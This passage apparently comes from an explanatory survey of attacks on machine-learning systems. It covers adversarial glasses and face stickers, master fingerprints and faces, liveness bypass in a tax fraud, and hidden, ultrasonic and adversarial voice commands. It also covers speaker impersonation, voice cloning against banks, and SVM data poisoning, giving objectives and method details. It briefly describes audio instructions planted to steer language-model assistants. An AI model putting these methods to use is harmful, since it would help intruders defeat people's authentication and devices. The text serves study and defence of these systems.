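An attacker may try to avoid being recognised, which is called dodging, or to be recognised as a particular person, which is called impersonation. In a presentation attack, she shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a mask, a photograph or one of Matsumoto's moulded fingerprints. In a video injection attack, she replaces the camera's video with her own. Many systems therefore run a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person in front of the sensor. It may ask the user to blink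 or turn her head, or it may look for the flatness of paper or the glow of a screen.

### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted an attack that a guard watching the camera feed would not notice. They adapted a 39-layer network, which Parkhi and colleagues had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities, into two smaller recognisers, one for ten people and one for 143. Both groups included three of the researchers, who would wear the disguises. These networks chose a name from a fixed list instead of comparing templates.

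On a computer, the researchers could fool the original network every time if they were free to change any pixel of the face. The average change was 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. But printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would have overwhelmed such small changes. They therefore changed only the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary freely.

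To impersonate a target t, they looked for one pattern r that works on a whole set X of photographs of the wearer:

minimise Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r), summed over every x in X.

The first term is the training loss with t as the correct answer, and for dodging the sign changes and the wearer's own name replaces t. TV is the total variation,

TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²],

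which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which cameras capture better than speckle and which look more like a design. NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances between the pixel's colour and 30 colours that the printer can produce, so it is zero for any colour on that list. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much the two penalties count. At each step the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on a face. Athalye and colleagues made this idea general a year later.

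Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents. The researchers stuck the paper onto real frames and took 30 to 50 photographs for each test. They worked in a room without outside windows, and the wearer stayed at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression. The last column of the table counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that the system still accepted about 92% of genuine attempts.

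| People the network knows | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | 97.2% | Male colleague | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
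| 143 | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier than impersonation, whose success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. Two of the six impersonation attempts failed completely once the system required a confident match. The younger man needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, for both of his attacks on the ten-person network. He was the only person photographed for its training who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him.

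These are strong results for a white-box attack, but three people in one room are a small sample. Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that let customers train a recogniser by uploading labelled photographs. They trained it on the same ten people. For each query it returned the three likeliest names with confidence scores. The attack tried 25 pairs of glasses at a time and moved them towards whichever had done best so far, aiming to minimise

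rank of the target × (top score / target's score).

If the target is third with a score of 10 and the leader has 60, this comes to 3 × 60 / 10 = 18. It falls to 1 when the target reaches first place. If the target isn't among the three names, the scores can't guide the search, so the program first tries to impersonate someone who is, which may bring the target into the top three.

All four impersonations that the researchers attempted succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. Early attacks on photograph classifiers needed thousands, a far higher number, partly because this recogniser had only ten names to choose from. The researchers edited the glasses into digital photographs for this test and did not wear them. They also hid 20 out of 20 faces from a standard face detector by digitally adding wigs, hats and other accessories.

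In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to generate the patterns for the glasses, and argued that the danger was greater than their first paper had shown.

### A sticker on a hat and a test by MITRE

Komkov and Petiushko's AdvHat, from 2019, put the pattern on a rectangular paper sticker at the front of a hat. It targeted ArcFace, a widely used public network that does compare templates. The sticker had to lower the similarity between the wearer's new template and her stored one below the threshold. To design it, they simulated how flat paper bends around a hat and tilts with the head. The attack was again white-box and aimed at dodging, although the stickers also had some effect on other networks.

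MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, attacked a commercial face identification service. It recorded the exercise in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* summarises the entry. The team reached the service through a valid account and used a substitute model to design a physical patch with expectation over transformation. The patch made the service return an identity that the team had chosen.

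This attack combined transfer from a substitute model with a physical object and a commercial target, which the glasses and hat attacks had not done. The public entry shows that it worked at least once for a team with a legitimate account. But the entry doesn't name the service or give a success rate, so a buyer of face recognition can't use it to estimate how often the attack would work on her own system.

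### Fingerprints that match many people

The attacks above start from one person's face. Others look for a trait that matches as many people as possible, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the victim. Phones were an attractive target because their small fingerprint sensors read only part of a fingertip. Users may place a different part on the sensor each time, so the phone stores several partial prints at enrolment and accepts a finger that matches any of them.

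Suppose a phone stores 12 partial prints, allows five attempts and has a false match rate of 0.1%. A stranger who tries five different fingers gets 5 × 12 = 60 comparisons. If these are independent, her chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8%, compared with 0.1% for a single comparison. One finger alone would give her 1.2%.

The comparisons aren't independent, for two reasons. First, partial prints from the same finger overlap, so a print that matches one of them is more likely to match another, and a second match on the same phone doesn't help the attacker. This makes the true figure for a random stranger lower than 5.8%. Second, some ridge patterns are common, and a print that has them matches many more people than average. An attacker who chooses such prints can do much better than a random stranger.

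Roy, Memon and Ross searched for these prints in *MasterPrint* (2017). Their figures, quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), illustrate both effects. At a false match rate of 0.1%, one MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the partial prints, 14 times the average. Each person had 12 partial prints on file, and the MasterPrint matched at least one of them for 10.6% of people. If the comparisons had been independent, it would have matched 1 − 0.986¹² ≈ 15.6% of people, so the matches clustered on the same people. Even so, a single attempt with this print matched about nine times as many people as a random print would.

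Boing Boing reported in a headline that such prints could unlock up to 65% of phones "in theory". The qualification is needed because the researchers compared stored images using matching software and didn't unlock actual phones. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* gives the narrower warning that the chance of finding a MasterPrint rises significantly when a device uses partial prints and stores several for each finger.

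Roy and colleagues could take a MasterPrint from a real finger or build one by adjusting minutiae, but the second method produced only a template, and an attacker needs an image to put a synthetic print on a fake finger. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues made such an image in *DeepMasterPrints* (2017) with a generative adversarial network. The network has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing fingerprints.

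After training, the generator turned every list of 100 numbers into a plausible print. Bontrager and colleagues searched for the best list with an evolutionary algorithm, which generated a batch of prints, counted how many people in a set of stored fingerprints each one matched, and drew the next batch from lists similar to those that matched the most people. Each search ran for three days. Like the search that produced the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues, it used no gradients, and the generator limited it to images that look like fingerprints.

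With 12 partial prints for each person, the print found by the search matched 23% of people at a false match rate of 0.1% and 77% at 1%. A random print would match about 1.2% and 11.4% if the comparisons were independent. Michigan State University's *Machine learning masters the fingerprint to fool biometric systems* rounds the first figure to one person in five and says only that the print could "potentially" fool a system. The search used VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, so an attacker targeting a different matcher would need the print to work on that one too. The attacker would also have to mould the image onto something that the sensor accepts as a finger.

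### Do master faces work?

In 2020 another group applied the same idea to faces, searching a face generator for "master faces", images that a recognition network would match to as many people as possible. Later studies, reviewed in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026), found that master faces worked only on outdated networks. They did no better than random faces against modern networks that the attacker couldn't inspect. The earlier searches often ended with poor solutions, and a master face made for one network rarely worked on another.

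Many companies rent face recognition from services such as Amazon Rekognition, and often say so publicly. In Paik and Hwang's solution, an attacker becomes a customer of the same service and sends it pairs of her own pictures to get similarity scores, so she doesn't need any scores from the system she plans to attack.

She can use these scores to work out how the service arranges faces, just as you can draw a map from a table of distances between towns without knowing which way is north. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the hidden templates of her pictures. The scores give her S = AᵀA, and a standard decomposition gives a matrix L with S = LᵀL. Then L = RA, where R is an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. She doesn't need to know R, because applying it to every template doesn't change which faces lie close together.

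The attacker maps 93,431 public photographs in this way, then looks for a small set of points that covers as many of the faces as possible, where a point covers every face within a chosen distance of it. Finding the best set exactly is intractable in general, but a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the point that covers the most new faces, is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many faces as the best set drawn from the same candidates. The attacker then uses an existing method to reconstruct a face for each point. For Amazon's service, the scores cost about $100.

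The table compares random faces with these master faces on Amazon's service, using a standard set of photographs called Labeled Faces in the Wild.

| Attempts allowed | False match rate | Random faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.098% | 0.199% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.294% | 0.817% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.046% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.014% | 0.059% |
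| 30 | 0.001% | 0.041% | 0.114% |

At these two false match rates, master faces multiplied the chance of success by 1.75 to 9.5 across all the tests, including those on public networks. But the chance was still small. With five attempts at a false match rate of 0.01%, an attacker would get into about one account in 700, compared with one in 2,000 with random faces. Some of the ratios are also based on very few matches. The smallest, 1.75, comes from a success rate of 0.014% on 10,572 faces, which is one or two people.

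The attack matters more when the attacker can try many accounts or the system searches a list. By the formula above, five master faces with a combined success rate of 0.143% would have a 76% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 enrolled people, compared with 39% for random faces. An operator who knows this will set a stricter threshold. Adding noise to the scores that the service sells would also spoil the attacker's map.

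Paik and Hwang's master faces look like white men, but they also matched women and people of other races. The researchers attribute the faces' appearance to the photographs used in the reconstruction step. They submitted every image digitally and did not attack a working product, so an intruder would still have to get a master face past a camera and a liveness check.

### The tax fraud in China

ATLAS also records a crime. According to PromptRiskDB's summary of the entry, the attackers bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, and used the details to register accounts in a tax system. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking eyes, then used a virtual camera application on modified phones to feed the videos to the face recognition service as if they were live. Once the system had accepted the victims'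 faces, the attackers issued invoices to supposed clients.

The dates and amounts are less certain than the method. In its entry on the fraud, MITRE says that two people began it in China in 2018 and puts the proceeds at $77 million. In a leaflet, MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million at a "foreign tax authority" and says that somebody submitted the case to ATLAS, so MITRE was passing on an account and had not investigated the fraud itself. In March 2021, the South China Morning Post covered the prosecution in Shanghai and put the value of the false invoices at about 500 million yuan, or $76 million.

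That is probably where the $77 million figure comes from. A company that buys a false invoice uses it to reduce its tax bill, so the treasury loses a fraction of the invoice's face value and the sellers earn a fee. The fraud was large, but the press account does not establish that two people took $77 million by fooling face recognition.

None of the recorded steps in the case involves an adversarial example, although MITRE's leaflet also calls it an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system. The videos showed the victims' real faces, so the matcher correctly matched them to the people on file. The system failed by accepting the videos as live, which a more accurate matcher would not have prevented.

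A fraudster with a good photograph of her victim has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern for a pair of glasses. The photograph works on any system that recognises the victim, and she doesn't need the model's parameters, a substitute model or queries. Adversarial accessories suit someone who has to appear in person, perhaps in front of a guard, or who wants to avoid recognition while looking ordinary. This may be partly why they are common in papers but hard to find in accounts of fraud.

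### Age checks and injected video

Facial age checks are easier to fool because they don't compare the user with anybody. The software estimates an age from the picture, and any face that looks old enough passes. In July 2025, when age checks under Britain's Online Safety Act came into force, PC Gamer reported that people could pass the check on the chat service Discord by pointing a phone at a character from the video game *Death Stranding*, and the magazine did so itself. The check asked users to open and close their mouths, and the game lets players change the character's expression.

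This was a presentation attack on a liveness check and required no knowledge of machine learning. The report is good evidence that the check could fail, but it doesn't show how many children got through or how long the trick kept working.

Official evidence on injected video is mostly indirect. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. It listed the use of a third-party webcam plugin during a live check as one warning sign. The warning is based on what banks suspected, and much of it concerns forged identity documents, so it doesn't include a count of successful injections.

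Standards have begun to treat injection separately from presentation attacks. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers the detection of presentation attacks, and a European technical specification from 2024, CEN/TS 18099, covers injected data. The 2025 revision of the Digital Identity Guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, added controls against injected and forged media. A check for the edge of a sheet of paper or reflections from a screen may miss an injected video, because no paper or screen was in front of a camera. The system also needs evidence about the source, such as whether the phone and the app are genuine.

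### Computing a face from its scores

The criminals in the tax case had to buy photographs. Kim and colleagues describe how an attacker could do without a photograph if the target system returns a score for how similar each submitted picture is to the enrolled face. With 100 such scores per victim, they produced images that Amazon Rekognition accepted as the victim 92.8% of the time. They used a threshold of 99 out of 100, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, rather than the default of 80.

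Each score gives the attacker one equation about the hidden template. In the two-number example, an attacker who submits pictures with the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets back 0.6 and 0.8, which together are the user's template. In a real attack, she doesn't know what templates the target system gives her pictures, so she uses templates from a public network instead. This works because well-trained networks arrange faces in similar ways. Real templates are also longer than 100 numbers, so the equations don't fully determine the user's template. She solves them as well as she can, then uses another network to generate a face with the resulting template.

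An earlier version of this attack, published in 2024, did reasonably well at low thresholds. When Kim and colleagues repeated it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, it succeeded 21% of the time at a threshold of 80 but only 0.33% at 99. They traced the shortfall to three errors and reduced each one:

- The target's network differs from the public one. A correction based on how the target scores the attacker's own pictures against each other makes up for some of this.
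- A hundred scores can't determine the whole template. Kim and colleagues chose pictures that lie along the directions in which faces vary most, so that the missing part matters less.
- The drawn face doesn't have exactly the template that the attacker asked for. They designed a more precise network to draw it.

The new version succeeded 99.9% of the time at a threshold of 80. On public networks, with a false match rate of one in a million, success ranged from 33% to 89%.

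The faces don't look much like the victims, yet some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person. They resemble adversarial examples in that the network accepts a likeness that a human checker would reject. The method is closer to Fredrikson and colleagues' model inversion, and the attacker draws a whole new face instead of making a small change to an existing picture.

Whether the attack is practical depends on who can see the scores. Kim and colleagues call their scenario practical, but *Casting the Net!*, from the same university and with two of the same authors, treats access to scores against an enrolled face as something only an insider would have. Most login screens show only whether the face was accepted. Kim and colleagues accept that hiding the scores would be a simple defence, though it wouldn't stop a developer who can read the service's raw responses. They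 also sent their images straight to the service, so an outsider would need a printed picture or an injected video to deliver them.

They also tested two defences that don't depend on hiding the scores from the attacker. The first spread templates more evenly, so that a few directions no longer captured most of the variation. The attack then succeeded 41% of the time at a false match rate of one in a million. The second used a network designed to keep its accuracy while arranging faces differently from how public networks do, and the attack's success rate was 0.13%.

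## How have voice assistants and speaker recognition been fooled?

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, while speaker recognition compares a voice with stored recordings to identify who is talking. Designers train speech recognisers to ignore differences between speakers, and speaker recognisers to ignore the words, so an attack on one may not work on the other. An intruder commanding a phone may need to fool both. In 2017, for example, Apple's Siri responded to "Hey Siri" only in the phone owner's voice, but then took commands from anyone.

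Voice assistants and speaker recognition systems usually begin by cutting the sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame they compute a short list of numbers, often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the sound's energy in different frequency bands. This step discards much of what people hear.

Audio is harder to attack than images for two main reasons. An image classifier outputs one label, but a speech recogniser outputs a sequence of letters or words, and many of them use what they have already processed to interpret the next frame. An attacker who wants a particular command must get the whole sequence right. Rooms also distort sound, because a microphone picks up echoes from the walls as well as the direct sound. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model this as a convolution:

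y(t) = Σ h(k)·x(t − k).

Here x is the sound played, y is the recording, and h(k) is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late. At 16,000 samples per second, echoes lasting 0.3 seconds mix each sample with 4,800 earlier ones, whereas a camera blurs a pixel mainly with its neighbours.

### Commands that sound like noise

The first attacks used garbled versions of spoken commands rather than hiding commands in ordinary speech. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues computed the MFCCs of a spoken command with unusually coarse settings, then converted them back into sound. The result kept enough information for a speech recogniser to identify the command but lost much of what people use to understand speech. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often misheard as "OK Google".

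Every mangled command selected for the test worked when played to a Samsung phone from 30 cm away in a quiet room. Over 95% of the people paid to transcribe the recordings transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, but the median transcription of the mangled version had as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds. Listeners did better with longer commands and familiar names such as Facebook.

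In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the attack from three metres away with background noise. The table gives the share of attempts in which two phones, or paid listeners, understood each command.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | People, normal | People, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
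| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

On average, phones understood 60% of the mangled commands and people understood 41%. However, mangling "Call 911" made it harder for phones to understand but no harder for people. The researchers suspect that American listeners recognised a familiar phrase. They had thought the recording was unintelligible, but an attacker who already knows what a recording says is a poor judge of whether strangers will understand it.

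"Hidden Voice Commands" also described a white-box attack on Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that used an older statistical model instead of a deep network. The attack built each command from scratch. Sphinx is much less sensitive than people to the length of a sound, so the attack gave each speech sound as few as four frames, compared with about a dozen in normal speech. To compensate for distortion from the loudspeaker, the program played its attempts aloud, recorded them and corrected the errors. One command took 32 hours to make.

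Sphinx recognised that command 82 of the 100 times it was played from half a metre away in a quiet room. The researchers judged that only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning. When they placed a mangled command between two ordinary sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. These commands seem meaningless to people, like the static-like images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, but anyone nearby would still hear them.

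### Inaudible commands

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that people couldn't hear at all by moving speech above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A speech recogniser can't interpret ultrasound either, but a microphone can turn it back into speech because its output isn't exactly proportional to its input. They approximate the output as

output = A·s + B·s²,

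where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. The attacker uses the voice signal m(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, so that s = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πf·t), where f is the frequency of the tone. Squaring the cosine gives a constant half plus a tone at twice the frequency, so the low-frequency part of the output is

B/2 + B·m(t) + B·m(t)²/2.

The middle term is the original voice. The microphone's filter then removes the remaining ultrasound and passes the voice to the recogniser.

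The attack worked on at least some functions of all 16 types of device the researchers tested, including phones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi. The maximum range for commands varied from 4 cm on an iPhone 6s to 175 cm on an iPhone 4s. An iPhone 6 Plus accepted no commands, although the attack could wake it from 2 cm. Most tests used laboratory equipment, but the researchers also built a portable version from a phone and less than $3 of parts. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a longer range for the same kind of attack, with 100% success on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Echo at two metres.

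DolphinAttack exploits a fault in the microphone and is not an adversarial example in the 2014 sense. The recogniser receives an intelligible recording of a command and transcribes it correctly, so a more accurate model would not help. A microphone that suppresses ultrasound would fix the fault.

### Changing a whole transcript

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, brought the small perturbations of the 2014 papers to speech. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that outputs a probability for every letter in each of 50 frames per second. Given a recording x and a target phrase t, they looked for a quiet addition δ:

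minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·loss(x + δ, t), subject to 20·log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|) ≤ τ.

The limit τ, in decibels, caps the loudest moment of the addition relative to the loudest moment of the recording. The attack starts with a high limit and lowers it each time it finds a solution, stopping when it can't find another. It adjusts the entire recording at once, whereas *Hidden Voice Commands* worked one frame at a time.

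The loss has to allow for the fact that nobody knows in advance which frame should produce which letter. DeepSpeech's training loss, called connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of every possible timing. The network can also output a blank, and the system merges repeated letters before deleting blanks. Suppose the target is the single letter "a" in two frames, with probabilities for "a" of 0.6 and 0.5 and blanks otherwise. Three sequences give the right text:

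- "a" twice, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a" then a blank, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- a blank then "a", with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 0.80, so the loss is −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22. The gradient of this loss shows how to change the sound to make the phrase more likely with any timing.

Carlini and Wagner added noise to 100 recordings to make a speech recognizer transcribe each one as ten chosen wrong phrases, and succeeded every time. The noise averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, so its peak amplitude was 2.8% of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. But 95% of the additions fell between −45 and −15 dB, and at −15 dB the peak is 18% of the recording's. The measure compares only the loudest moments, so listeners might hear the noise during pauses even if speech masks it elsewhere.

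The method could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen phrase, using added sound that averaged −20 dB. Hiding speech was easier, as added sound below −45 dB made DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase as silence.

The fast gradient sign method could cause errors but couldn't produce a chosen phrase, because moving further in the same direction soon stopped reducing the loss. Carlini and Wagner treat this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples fails for audio. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Goodfellow and colleagues had used the method on images only to cause a wrong label, whichever it was.

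None of these recordings worked when played through the air. Carlini and Wagner could make them withstand artificial noise by increasing the added distortion by about 10 dB, or MP3 compression by increasing it by about 15 dB, but they did not solve the problem of how loudspeakers and rooms change the sound.

### Playing the attack through the air

At about the same time, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs in *CommanderSong*. An attacker could spread these songs by radio or online video. The researchers had full access to a model for Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. To help the attack work when the songs were played aloud, they added random noise while computing the changes to the audio, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged over views of an object.

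The researchers knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they played the songs from 1.5 metres away, recorded them on an iPhone and sent the recordings to Kaldi. It decoded 60% to 96% of the words correctly, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. They call this the success rate, but it isn't necessarily the share of commands that would have worked.

The robust versions were also much noisier. The added sound had less than 4% of the song's power in songs sent directly to Kaldi, but about 70% in songs played aloud. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs played aloud, and many blamed the loudspeaker. No listener could identify a word of the command, so victims might hear the attack without recognising it.

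Some of the songs also fooled iFLYTEK's dictation app, whose model the researchers had not seen. The app transcribed "open the door" and "good night" every time, but never "airplane mode on". None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked. The researchers suggested defending against the attack by lowering the sampling rate of incoming audio to 70% of the original. This cut the success rate of songs played aloud to 8%, while the system still recognised 91% of ordinary commands. An attacker who knew of this defence could account for the lower rate when making the songs, as Carlini and Wagner had done with MP3 compression.

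Other researchers simulated room acoustics. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) includes echoes and noise in the optimisation and reports a 100% success rate through both loudspeakers and radio, with no listener hearing the target phrase. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) computes echoes for many combinations of room size, microphone position and reverberation, and optimises the attack across them. According to *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), Chen and Sakuma reported success from up to six metres away without a direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

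Making an attack both robust and quiet remains difficult. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) observes that people can typically hear attacks designed for playback. It is easier to cause errors of any kind, which would disrupt dictation, than to produce a specific command, such as one that places an order. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played 100 altered sentences to smartphones indoors, and the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered sentences played the same way.

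Recent work targets assistants built on language models that accept sound directly. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) played computed noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model. The researchers suggest that an attacker could order an assistant to send money, but they tested the model's text output, not a payment. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested spoken instructions that overlap with the user's own speech, including instructions in a foreign language at distances of 2 to 5 metres. An attacker can try such instructions without computing a perturbation.

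### Passing as another speaker

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced FakeBob, a black-box attack on speaker recognition. It slightly alters one person's speech so that the system accepts it as another person's, while the words stay the same and people still hear the first speaker. The attacker needs access to the system's scores.

If a system can recognize several speakers, FakeBob must raise the target's score above both the threshold and every other speaker's score. The threshold is secret, so the attack first estimates it from the system's scores and decisions. It then follows a gradient, which it estimates with the random-noise method of Ilyas and colleagues, using 50 queries per step.

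The FakeBob attack succeeded 99% of the time against the main open-source speaker recognition systems, but the researchers had set the thresholds so that these systems accepted roughly one in ten ordinary impostors, which is far too lenient for a bank. The result against Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, is more impressive because that service accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors. FakeBob still got past it every time, using at most 2,500 queries on average.

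Microsoft's Azure service returned no numerical scores, so Chen and colleagues crafted their altered recordings on an open-source system and then tried them on Azure. When Azure had to pick a speaker from a group, it identified 26% of the recordings as the intended person. When it had to verify one person saying a fixed phrase, it rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, which excludes the 190 rejected recordings. Counting them, the attack succeeded once in 200 attempts.

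When played through the air to one open-source system, the attack worked every time at up to one metre, 70% of the time at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. On Azure it worked 70% of the time at one metre, but the researchers played only recordings that had already fooled Azure as files. Multiplying that rate by the success rate for files gives an overall success rate of about 18% of the original recordings.

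The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) argues that FakeBob's use is limited because it takes several minutes per recording. This delay would matter if a system asked for a new phrase on each call, but not if the attacker could prepare a fixed phrase in advance. Researchers still test attacks largely in controlled conditions. For *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), they built a dataset by playing and re-recording attacks in a soundproof studio to keep out background noise.

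### Imitated and cloned voices

No human listens to an automated telephone check, so an attacker can simply imitate the customer. In DolphinAttack, Zhang and colleagues had already tried a crude version of this on Siri. They enrolled one synthetic voice on an iPhone and played "Hey Siri" in 89 others, 35 of which woke it. They also woke it with a phrase spliced from the enrolled voice saying "he", "cake", "city" and "carry". They did not compute a perturbation to deceive the speaker check in either test.

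In May 2017 the BBC reported that the non-identical twin of its reporter Dan Simmons had got into Simmons's HSBC account by mimicking his voice. The twin failed seven times before the system accepted him. He could see balances and recent transactions but couldn't withdraw money.

With voice cloning, an attacker no longer needs a person who can imitate the victim. The software learns a voice from a recording and can then generate speech in that voice for any sentence. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice used a clone of his own voice to pass the telephone check at Lloyds Bank, after several failed attempts. The following month, Guardian Australia reported that its journalist Nick Evershed had got into his own account with Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, using a clone made from four minutes of audio. In November 2024 the BBC reported that a clone of its reporter Shari Vahl's voice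 had passed checks at Santander and Halifax.

The journalists tested working services, which most of the research on perturbations did not. But they had clean recordings of their own voices and knew the personal details a caller also had to give, such as a date of birth or customer number. We can't estimate from a few successful calls how often a criminal would get through.

The best-known thefts with cloned voices deceived people instead of software. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that a British energy company had transferred €220,000 after its chief executive took a call from someone he thought was his German boss. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI. In 2023 the New York Times described a call to Bank of America in which the caller used a synthetic copy of a customer's voice to request a transfer, but the banker became suspicious. Neither case shows that a cloned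 voice defeated an automated check.

Some services add a detector for synthetic speech, so attackers have a reason to combine imitation with computed changes to the audio. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo altered cloned speech to remove the traces these detectors use. Their university reported success rates of up to 99% within six attempts on the weaker systems. A single four-second attack on Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose to over 40% in less than 30 seconds.

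In March 2024, when OpenAI previewed a tool that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, it recommended that banks phase out voice authentication. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity.

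## How have models been attacked through their training data?

Poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas most of the attacks described so far leave the trained model unchanged. Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, as in the early experiments on spam filters. Measuring the model's accuracy reveals this damage but can miss a backdoor, which has no effect until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

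### One bad example among a hundred

Suppose a spam filter puts its threshold halfway between the average score of legitimate mail and the average score of spam. Ten legitimate messages average 1 and ten spam messages average 5, so the threshold is 3. If an attacker gets one message with a score of 12 into the legitimate set, the average of that set rises to 2 and the threshold rises to 3.5, so spam that scores 3.2 now gets through.

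Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to find the most damaging example for a more sophisticated classifier. Their attacker looks for a poisoned example x_c that solves

maximise Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ)), summed over examples that the attacker has set aside,

where f is the score from a classifier trained on the clean data plus x_c, and yₖ is the correct label, +1 or −1. An example with the label +1 adds nothing to the sum if its score is 1 or more, 0.5 if its score is 0.5, and 2 if its score is −1, which is a mistake.

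The poisoned example x_c affects f only through training, but the attacker can work out which way to move it without retraining the classifier for every position she considers. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on the examples closest to it or on the wrong side of it, and their influence changes smoothly as x_c moves. Biggio and colleagues derived a formula for that change, which gives the gradient. The attack starts with a copy of a real example under the wrong label, moves it a small step in the direction that raises the sum, updates the classifier, and repeats until the sum stops rising.

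The attack was tested on classifiers that tell two handwritten digits apart, each trained on 100 images. In the example runs, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling the image without altering it raised the error rate far less. As the attacker altered a 7 labelled "1", the digit gradually straightened at the bottom until it looked more like a 1.

One image in a hundred is 1% of the training data, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. They argue more persuasively that outsiders can rarely edit a company's training data but can often contribute to it. Malware researchers, for instance, collect samples from websites and from honeypots (decoy machines that invite attacks), and a malware author can send samples to both.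 *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) extends the point to any classifier that its operators retrain on data collected during use.

### Did Twitter users poison Tay?

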